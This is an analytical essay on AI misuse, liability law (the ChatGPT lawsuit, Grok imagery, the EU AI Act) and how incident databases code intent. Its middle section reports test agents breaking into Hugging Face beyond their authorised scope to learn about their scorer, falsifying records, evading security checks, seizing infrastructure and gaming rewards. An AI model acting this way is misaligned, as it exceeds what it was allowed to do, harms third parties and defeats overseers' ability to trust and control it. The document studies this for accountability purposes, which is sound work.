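In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm was caused at least partly by his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both OpenAI's arguments and the parents' allegations are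 claims in a lawsuit, not findings.

OpenAI's list combines several claims that need different evidence. The terms may show that the use was unauthorised, but if anything they suggest it was foreseeable, because a company seldom prohibits something it has never imagined. California's standard jury instruction makes misuse a complete defence only if it was so "highly extraordinary" that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot seems to fall far short of that standard.

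Foreseeability wouldn't decide the case alone. The parents would still have to show that a defect or carelessness contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI could argue that its warnings and referrals were reasonable. If ChatGPT itself suggested presenting questions as fiction, as the parents say, it would be odd to blame the user alone for getting around the safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Because that statement came after his death, the company's earlier test results would be better evidence of what it knew at the time.

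Private developers such as OpenAI define misuse of their products in usage policies. A developer lists prohibited uses, sets age limits, and reserves the right to close accounts. It may back these rules with filters or identity checks, but many rules depend on users' honesty.

The policies set out what honest customers should avoid and give a developer grounds to remove dishonest ones. They can also help a provider define its product's intended purpose under the AI Act and avoid the duty to assist a customer who changes that purpose. Their authority over anyone else is weaker. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude image never agreed to the image generator's terms, and the EU's Product Liability Directive prevents makers from using a contract to exclude their liability to injured people.

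A usage policy is evidence of what the developer claimed to want, and enforcing it is evidence that the developer meant it. If a company bans fraud but watches thousands of accounts send scam letters and closes none of them, the ban is weak evidence of its intent. Someone classifying incidents from the published policy alone would still label all of those cases misuse against the developer's intent.

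### Grok and the European ban on intimate imagery

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained new image-editing tools. Users then created and shared an "avalanche" of non-consensual sexualised images of women and girls directly on X, Musk's social network, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. Authorities almost immediately opened investigations into X under the EU's laws on online platforms and on personal data.

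Musk first put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later in January, X announced technical limits on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Since the company could add limits within weeks, it could probably have added some before launch, although it's unclear how well they would have worked.

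The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate imagery, now part of the AI Act, applies from 2 December 2026, so it can't be used against what Grok produced the previous winter. It covers realistic pictures, video and audio of identifiable people, as well as child sexual abuse material. The official text on EUR-Lex sets different tests for providers and deployers.

A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

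| Case | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs, with no check that they consent | Prohibited, because of its purpose | Prohibited if the deployer uses it for that |
| A general image editor undresses people on request and has no filter | Prohibited, because safeguards are missing | Allowed for ordinary editing |
| The editor has up-to-date filters, and a deployer gets past them by rewording a request | Depends on whether the provider should have foreseen the trick, and how it responds to reports of it | Prohibited |
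| Someone substantially retrains an openly released model to produce such images | Probably allowed for the original provider | Prohibited if the deployer makes such images |
| A shop's clothes-fitting tool accidentally produces a nude image | Prohibited if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards were inadequate | Allowed, because it was an accident |

The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity, so a man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photograph for his own amusement is apparently outside the ban on use. He may still be committing a crime, because the amendments leave criminal law in place and refer to a separate directive on violence against women. But most people who made such images with Grok were presumably private users, and the AI Act affects them mainly through what it requires of the provider.

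Debate over safeguards shaped the drafting of the AI Omnibus. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update* reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt developers and users of systems with effective measures against non-consensual nude images. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that providers who took proper precautions and didn't explicitly facilitate such images shouldn't be liable for misuse by third parties or jailbreaks. Euronews (2026) describes the provisional agreement of 7 May as making developers of large models directly responsible if their systems are used to create these images.

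The final text is narrower than that description. A single successful jailbreak doesn't put a provider in breach, but the provider must take account of foreseeable ways around its safeguards and respond to misuse that it observes or learns about. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, which it doesn't quantify. Suppose an image editor handles five million requests a day and one in 10,000 seeks a prohibited image. A filter that stops 99% of these 500 requests still lets through five images a day, or about 1,800 a year. Regulators will have to decide whether that is adequate when no competitor does better.

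### Who should carry the duty?

One argument for making developers responsible for preventing misuse is that they can often do so at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should usually place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer can install one filter for millions of users, whereas the police would have to find offenders one at a time. Only the developer can take some measures, such as removing sexual images from the training data to make a model worse at producing them.

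Developers also tend to know more than users. Anderljung and Hazell describe them as being in a privileged position to assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release. A developer can also see how often its safeguards fail across all users, while someone who asks for one picture sees only that result.

Both advantages have limits. Anderljung and Hazell warn that assessments won't catch everything, because the possible uses of large models are hard to foresee. Filters also make mistakes. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download also loses much of its control. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The developer can't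 police strangers' computers, but it chose to publish the model and could have considered the filter's weakness first.

The case for holding users responsible is that they choose to misuse the software. A fraudster who uses it to write a letter has decided to commit fraud, and the software company did not write the letter any more than a pen manufacturer would have. Many capabilities are also dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad ends. An image editor that can realistically replace clothing is useful to a shop selling coats, and a developer that must prevent every abuse may remove the feature for everyone.

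This is a good argument for punishing the fraudster, but a weaker one for excusing everyone else. Two parties can both be responsible for the same harm. If a bank leaves its vault open and a thief steals from it, both are at fault. Comparative fault divides the damages between them, but the thief's guilt doesn't mean that the bank was careful. The argument from choice also assumes that the user is able to choose well. It applies fully to someone who spends an evening looking for a way around a filter, but much less to a driver lulled into inattention or a child in crisis, especially if the product's design contributed to what the person did.

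Sometimes neither the developer nor the user is the best place to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a design for a toxin is dangerous only if somebody can make and distribute the toxin, which is why chemical weapons controls concentrate on restricting ingredients. A bank may prevent more harm from scam letters by delaying suspicious transfers than a developer could by trying to recognise every dishonest letter.

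Responsibility should probably depend on how much control each party has at the time. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor use and correct failures, so it should have a continuing duty to do so. If people can download the model, the developer's strongest duty comes before release. In both cases, people who intend harm should remain fully responsible for it. The EU's ban on intimate imagery comes fairly close to this approach, since which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how a provider distributes its system.

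### Estimating misuse before it happens

A duty to prevent foreseeable misuse is fair only if developers have some way to foresee it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a three-stage assessment of how likely people are to use a given system for a given malicious purpose.

The first stage is to assess whether the harm is plausible, meaning whether the system can do the harmful thing at all. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, which means trying to misuse the system as an adversary would. They need not complete the harmful task if the system can do something close to it. They can also leave a safety margin, because later improvements may give a model abilities it narrowly lacks today.

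The second stage is performance, or how well the system does the task. Researchers measure quality, reliability and cost, and compare the system with what people could already do without it. Suppose a new image editor can undress people in photographs, but only after an hour of work and with blurry results. Existing apps would serve an abuser better, so the editor adds little danger. If it produces convincing images in ten seconds at no charge, its developer should expect people to use it for this purpose.

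The third kind of evidence is observed use. Companies can investigate it by monitoring user accounts, and outsiders can use journalism, open-source investigations and incident databases. This is the most direct evidence about people's intentions, but it comes after release. Offenders also try to hide what they do, so finding few cases may mean only that investigators missed others.

Goldstein and Sastry's stages for malicious use of general-purpose systems help interpret the EU's phrase "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", though they didn't design them as a legal test. A tester who gets one prohibited image after hundreds of attempts has established plausibility. To show that the outcome is reproducible, she would need something closer to a performance test, in which ordinary users regularly get such images.

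When testers can't get a model to do a harmful task, the result is harder to interpret than a success, because they may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They mention research in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. Testers can strengthen a negative result by training the model to do the harmful task. If it still can't, it is unlikely to manage the task without that training, although even this isn't conclusive.

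Who runs the tests also matters. A company's own staff know the model best, but they may lack expertise in a particular crime and may feel pressure to play down risks before a launch. Outside testers bring wider expertise, but confidentiality agreements could discourage them from reporting what they find. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that an independent body could oversee the testing, and that governments could require a few tests for the most serious risks while companies handle the rest.

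Testing also creates a record of what a company knew, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer fewer tests. A foreseeability standard reduces that incentive by holding a company responsible for misuse it should have expected, even if it never tested for it. For example, people had been using nudify apps for a few years, so the developer of Grok should have expected users to try the same with it.

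## Harmful actions that AI agents take on their own initiative

AI agents sometimes cause harm without any user doing something wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, and no outsider had tampered with the agents. They found the target themselves and spent about three days on it, whereas in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

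The usual categories have no obvious place for a system that steadily pursues something nobody asked for. "Misuse" doesn't fit here, because no person meant any harm. "Malfunction" is closer, since OpenAI had asked for something else, but it is an odd word for hundreds of agents that shared tools, divided up the work and tried another route when one failed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a program and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that they wouldn't hide what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

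Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on them. They found they could leave one another messages on a shared internal server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on the company's live systems, took credentials and private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents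 ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

METR's explanation is that the agents were mistaken about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the named weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they looked for ways to get past the check they expected, and hoped that Hugging Face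 held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how it worked.

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Access to the scorer or information about it was mentioned by 97 agents, solutions or other agents' attempts by 89, and helping other agents by 21. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents and solutions for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. METR and OpenAI therefore disagree mostly about emphasis.

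Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. METR found that such concerns very rarely changed what the agents did, and it found no agent that tried to alert a human.

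### Other cases from 2026

On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some ran on a different unreleased model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one model.

OpenAI also found smaller cases when it reviewed its training records. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that couldn't set one, so it took full control of its machine and changed the clock. Neither case seems to have hurt anyone, but both agents received a reward for what they did.

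The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which large AI companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. The frequency of such incidents is unknown, because nobody has published the number of agent runs that went as planned and outsiders mostly learn of the failures that companies choose to disclose.

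### Four labels for one attack

A coder could defend at least four labels for the Hugging Face case.

| Label | Argument for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Malfunction** | The agents departed from the task that OpenAI had set | The agents' organised pursuit of a goal |
| **Misalignment** | Training had rewarded similar behaviour, and the agents recognised that they were out of scope | The warnings that OpenAI's staff received |
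| **Developer negligence** | OpenAI had seen related behaviour for weeks and restarted the tests | The agents' choice of target and methods |
| **"AI, intentional"** | The agents expected the break-in to help them reach their goal | Who set the goal, and who could have stopped them |

The argument for "malfunction" is the simplest. The agents had instructions to use one named weakness, and they did something else. OpenAI calls their actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tasks. The programmer Simon Willison also calls the attack "accidental" in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The case would also count as a malfunction under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because that category includes loss of control. But the label also covers the bank assistant that misquoted an overdraft fee, and the fix for that error, checking answers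 against a price list, wouldn't have prevented the attack.

The term "misalignment" is more specific about the cause. Google DeepMind's definition requires a system to cause harm knowingly, against its developer's intent, for reasons present in the system or its training. OpenAI found such reasons in a training run that contributed to the main model. Agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often as training went on, and some of this behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI accepts the term, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

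The models' behavior depended on their setting as well as their training. In OpenAI's early experiments after the attack, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. Someone classifying the incident, or a developer deciding what to fix, would miss this if they blamed only the training.

The argument for negligence comes from OpenAI's own chronology:

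- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the shared server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses they had found.
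- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents had a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. But OpenAI did respond in early July, and the agents then used a previously unknown weakness. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

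OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages. This would help the company under the identification doctrine, which looks at what senior people knew. A court that instead combined employees' knowledge could consider the May team's observations together with the June responders'. Negligence looks like a reasonable label on the published facts. Recklessness would require evidence that somebody saw the danger to outsiders and went ahead anyway, which a company's report on its own conduct is unlikely to include. METR didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

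The category "AI, intentional" comes from the MIT causal taxonomy, which defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definition fits here because the agents expected to get into Hugging Face's systems and wanted access because it might help them pass the test. It fits much better than it does for a system that people have programmed to deceive, because no person chose this act, although OpenAI did set the goal of passing the test.

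"Misalignment" describes the agents' part and "negligence" describes OpenAI's, so a database that codes each actor separately can record both. Whether to add "intentional" to the agents' entry depends on what the word means for a machine.

### Testing for intention without assuming consciousness

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention without relying on what, if anything, an AI system experiences. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

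More exactly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if guaranteeing the same outcome under some alternative act would make the alternative at least as good for the agent:

*expected value of the chosen act* ≤ *expected value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed*

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for passing a test. If it keeps to its task, it has a 10% chance of passing. If it breaks into a company's server, it learns how the scorer works and its chance rises to 60%, but it loses 5 points for the effort. The break-in also exposes customers' data, which does not affect the agent's score.

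| What is guaranteed | Value of keeping to the task | Value of breaking in | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 55 | |
| The agent learns how the scorer works | 60 | 55 | Yes |
| The agent has access to the server | 60 | 55 | Yes, as a means |
| Customers' data becomes public | 10 | 55 | No |

The agent breaks in to learn how the scorer works, since it would have no reason to do so if it already knew. It would still have that reason if the data were going to leak anyway, so the leak is a side effect.

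People often act for several reasons, which the simple test can miss. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to save tax, but who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. They therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. She also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but this doesn't count as intended because her choice doesn't depend on it.

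The definition builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Under their definition, if an agent acts in order to influence something, it intends the best result it could get. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video app that earns points whenever a user keeps watching. The app scores highest when users fall asleep with it running, but it can't cause them to fall asleep. On the 2018 definition, the app intends the "watching" of sleeping users but not the watching it causes by showing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision causes it, at least in the agent's own model of the world. Under this condition, a lucky result in an incident doesn't count as part of the agent's plan.

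An AI system's model of the world is hard to read, so one proposed test relies on behaviour instead. An investigator guarantees the outcome in question, then watches whether the system changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, researchers had trained a program on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not its aim, although it had seemed to be throughout training. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

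Ward and colleagues also applied this test to GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him an ambulance.

The test can also give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. It is hard to guarantee one outcome for a language model without changing something else that affects its reply.

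A more basic worry is that the behavioural test is too easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so under this test it would "intend" the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the system always makes the best available choice and changes course only when it benefits. No real model is that consistent, but they argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful.

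### Applying the test to the July attack

The agents' records contain a rough version of this experiment, because the agents continued the attack when they already had a way to produce the correct flags. Getting the flags therefore can't explain the attack on its own, which supports METR's view that the agents were mainly concerned with the scorer. It doesn't rule out OpenAI's view, because the agents could have had the flags and still lacked a working solution that used the named weakness.

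In a better experiment, researchers would tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If the new agents submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face, that would be good evidence that the original agents had attacked it to learn about the scorer. If the new agents attacked anyway, some other aim, such as helping agents with other tasks, would look more important. METR couldn't have tried this on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack.

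Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both could be right that the agents didn't intend the damage, but the break-in was still intentional under the definition, because the agents broke in to learn about the scorer. Hugging Face's cleanup and its customers' exposure were side effects.

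This is narrower than the MIT definition, which would also count the exposure of private data as intentional if the agents expected it. Database maintainers who use the label "AI, intentional" should state which meaning they have adopted, for the same reason that they need a rule for the sales director who foresees his customers' debts.

### Evidence of an agent's aims

Most of the evidence of the July agents' aims comes from their reasoning traces, the text that a model writes for itself before it acts. These traces are more direct evidence than anything available about the aims of a company's executives, but the reasons a model writes down might not be what caused its behaviour. There is some reason to trust them in this case, because the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning and discussed cheating in it quite openly.

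METR's reading of those traces is less reliable. It had about 1,300 records, many millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to say that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The model was also one of the two involved in the attack. METR worries that its account may be too charitable as a result, and can't rule out that the model misled it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report before publication, although METR says it disclosed any important redactions.

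Persistence is weaker evidence. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they could work, which fits a strong drive to pass, but a faulty program can also repeat an action for days. Dropping a method that no longer helps is stronger evidence. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the programs in its tests. When its helpers found none, it seemed to abandon the attack. However, its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

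AI agents' attempts to alter their records look incriminating, since concealment often suggests that a person knows he is doing wrong. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% falsified some entries, apparently all in small tests. METR also found that agents frequently reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks.

When METR found agents reasoning about altering records, the purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. Signs that agents were hiding from people were rare and weak. The clearest examples included giving harmful changes to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. A reader responding to an investigator's post on Planned Obsolescence suggested that hiding information may just be one useful way to complete a task. The records mostly support this. They show that the agents tried to deceive a grader,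 which is bad in itself, but they are poor evidence of a general plan to escape human control.

Some of the agents' behaviour can't be explained simply as each agent trying to pass its own test. Agents gave up their remaining chances in order to run risky experiments for the others. One had a large budget left when the others urged it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were already close to nothing. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings, which may explain this. Someone classifying the case who had to record a single aim for all 700 agents would leave this behaviour out.

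### Does talk of AI intent protect companies?

Some people will object that attributing intent to AI systems is anthropomorphic. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Murray Shanahan against describing AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". These words can suggest feelings, guilt or a capacity to respond to punishment. Writing in a record that the AI intended the attack may also lead readers to treat the AI as the culprit and pay less attention to the company that trained it, switched off its safeguards and restarted the tests.

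Ward and colleagues answer the first objection by giving "intends" a testable meaning. The claim that the agents attacked to learn about the scorer predicts what they would do if told how it worked, and that prediction could turn out false. Saying that the agents malfunctioned predicts much less. Readers may still take "intends" in its ordinary sense, so a database might do better to write "act served the system's goal" than "intentional".

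Denying that an AI system had intent can protect companies as easily as asserting it. Describing the July attack as "accidental" or as having "no malicious intent" makes it sound like bad luck. Evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal makes the developer's choices look more important, because OpenAI set the goal and its training rewarded similar shortcuts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention, so a finding about one needn't settle the other. The law can also separate them, for example by holding developers to the standard of reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin favour, regardless of the system's intent.

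If a database has only one field for the responsible entity, choosing "AI" leaves the company out of the count.

### Recording agent incidents

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions that would be a reasonable start for an agent incident form: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed.

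With answers to these questions, a coder could describe what an agent did without first choosing between "malfunction" and "intentional". The entry for July could record that OpenAI had authorised one target, that the agents attacked another, that many of the agents recognised this, and that they mostly did it to learn about the scorer. A reader who preferred a different definition of intent could reclassify the case from the same entry.

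The seven questions leave out the developer's conduct, so the form would need a field for the warnings a company received and how it responded to each. The form should also name the source of every answer. In the July case, METR is the main source on the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI is the main source on the warnings it received.

METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the last question requires running the model again under changed conditions, as does the formal test of intention. METR has asked for outside experts to be allowed to do this and to analyse training data. A company has good reasons to restrict access to a model that has just broken into somebody else's servers, but it could keep a copy for investigators to run on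 isolated machines.

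## How incident databases record intent and actors

METR's staff spent six days inside OpenAI studying what the July agents did and why. Most AI incidents never get an investigation like that. Someone submits a news story to a database, and an editor turns it into a short record. How much a reader can learn about intent from that record depends on the story and on which fields the editor had to fill in.

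### From a news story to a record

Suppose a newspaper reports the hypothetical bank's leak. On 3 March, someone sent the bank a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the bank's AI assistant emailed a customer's statements to an outside address. A reader submits the story to the AI Incident Database.

Atherton and McGregor distinguish reports, which are source documents, from incidents, which are the editors' own accounts of events. The editor saves the story's link, headline, author, dates and full text, word for word, then checks whether the database already covers the leak. If a second newspaper covers the leak or the customer sues the bank, the editor adds a report to the same incident.

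The editor also decides whether the event qualifies. It must be a specific event that involves an identifiable AI system, caused or nearly caused harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and is supported by adequate evidence. The harm must also be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Intent doesn't affect this decision, because the database accepts accidental, negligent and malicious harm.

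The editor then fills in the incident's own fields.

| Field | Entry for the leak | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Bank's AI Assistant Reportedly Sent Customer's Statements to Attacker | Use cautious wording for anything unproven |
| **Date** | 3 March | Use the date of the event, not of the story |
| **Developer** | The software company, if the newspaper names it | Don't guess the developer from a product's style or popularity |
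| **Deployer** | The bank and the attacker | Include anyone who intentionally used the system |
| **Harmed party** | Bank customers | Name a private person only if the name adds something |
| **Implicated systems** | Chatbots | Add the product's name if the source gives it |

The deployer field doesn't show which of the two meant harm. If nobody has identified the attacker, editors enter a role such as "scammers" instead of "unknown actor". That role strongly hints at intent, but a company's name doesn't. The bank would also be the deployer in the misquoted overdraft fee case, so a search for incidents with the bank as deployer would return both incidents.

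The editor also writes a description of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor advise leaving out "the editor's interpretation of intent", moral judgements and speculation about motives, which is sensible for a database that records public allegations without ruling on them. The editor can write that hidden instructions led the assistant to send the statements, but shouldn't add that the attacker probably wanted to blackmail the customer.

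Editors still make some judgement about intent when they choose the verb for an incident's title. In Atherton and McGregor's template for a misuse title, AI-generated material "impersonated, defrauded, targeted, or coerced" somebody. In their template for a technical failure, a system does something wrong and causes harm. An editor who writes "defrauded" has decided that someone acted deliberately, or at least that the source alleges it.

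Editors can also consider an incident in terms of misuse, failure and security, but these categories overlap and are aids to thinking, not separate types of record. McGregor's slides on the NIST website add that when a model runs on a company's own servers, misusing it for a request it isn't supposed to serve is also a security incident. By this rule, using a company's assistant to write a scam letter becomes a security incident once the company decides that the assistant shouldn't write such letters, even though the fraudster does nothing differently.

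Two other editorial rules affect what researchers can find out about intent. First, a campaign by the same people with the same aim can count as a single incident, so several hundred scam letters might be recorded once. Second, editors change a description only if new information alters the essential event, the harm or the AI system's role. Suppose a court finds two years later that the bank's managers had ignored a warning about hidden instructions. The editor could attach the judgment as a report and perhaps add an optional note, but the description might stay the same, and someone who read only the description would not learn about the warning.

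### CSET's two questions about intent

Outside organisations can add further fields, called taxonomies, to the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies. CSET has contributed two that include a question about intent. For both, two annotators classified each incident independently before others reviewed their work.

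CSET's first taxonomy has a field called "Probable level of intent". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists three options for this field, with counts that add up to 100 incidents.

| Option | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | The harm arose, or very probably arose, from the system acting in an unexpected way | 72 |
| **Deliberate or expected** | The system acted, or very probably acted, more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected | 4 |
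| **Unclear** | The evidence is contradictory or too thin | 24 |

Despite the field's name, these definitions depend on whether the system surprised the people responsible for it. Read literally, they would class the bank's loans as "deliberate or expected" if the managers expected the assistant to sell credit to whoever would take it, even though nobody wanted the debts. They would class the leaked statements as an "accident", because the attacker wasn't responsible for the assistant and its behaviour surprised everyone who was. The figure of 72 accidents therefore isn't a count of cases in which nobody meant harm.

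In its second taxonomy, CSET replaced this field with the question "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, the answer shows whether the system was designed to do harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the expected one. That implies at least three possible answers: the system wasn't designed to do harm, it did the harm it was designed to do, or it did a different harm. An autonomous weapon that hits an enemy position and one that hits a wedding party would get different answers, which is an improvement on a simple yes or no.

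The question covers systems that someone "developed or deployed" to do harm, but its explanation mentions only design. If a fraudster clones a woman's voice with an ordinary commercial tool, an annotator following the question could answer yes, because the fraudster deployed the tool for a scam. An annotator following the explanation would answer no, as with the misquoted overdraft fee, because nobody designed the tool for scams.

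Annotators using the second taxonomy also record whether an incident was a test or demonstration, whether developers or users ran it, and whether this happened in controlled or real operating conditions. A researcher could use these answers to separate jailbreaks by people testing safeguards from those by criminals, which matters because most of the attacks Hoffmann found were experiments.

CSET's definition of AI harm doesn't include intent. It requires a person or thing that was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page charts results by sector, level of autonomy and type of discrimination, but not by intent.

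### The OECD framework and the AIAAIC repository

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out the OECD's 2025 framework, whose 29 criteria are meant to let countries report AI incidents in a common way. The abstract lists four aims: understanding incidents in different contexts, identifying high-risk systems, assessing risks, and evaluating AI's effects on people and the planet. Determining intent is not among them, although the framework is plainly meant for deliberate harm as well as errors. The OECD's introduction to it, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, opens with a woman deceived by someone posing as Brad Pitt.

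The AIAAIC repository collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident databases, lists "Operator(s)" as the repository's field for responsible parties, whereas the AI Incident Database at the time had separate fields for the developer and the party responsible for the system. A single operator field creates much the same problem as putting attackers under "deployer". The operator of a voice-cloning tool could be the company that runs it or a person who uses it for fraud, and a coder would have to decide which to enter before classifying the operator's intent.

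The repository's later harm taxonomy, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), aims to help the public, journalists and civil society groups recognise and report harm. It argues that earlier taxonomies were designed mainly for policymakers. Someone who has lost money can usually describe the loss but may not know whether a criminal or a software fault caused it. Starting with the harm therefore makes reporting easier, but it leaves someone else to determine intent.

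Combining incident databases doesn't give them a shared definition of intent. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from the MIT, OECD and AIAAIC collections in *When AI Fails, What Works?* to study how organisations respond to incidents. They found that the collections define harm, risk and incident differently, and warn that direct comparisons may be inconsistent. They could still pool the articles because all three collections document actual or potential harm. A researcher who wanted to count intentional incidents would have to go back to the articles and apply one definition of intent to all of them.

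### How the MIT tracker codes intent

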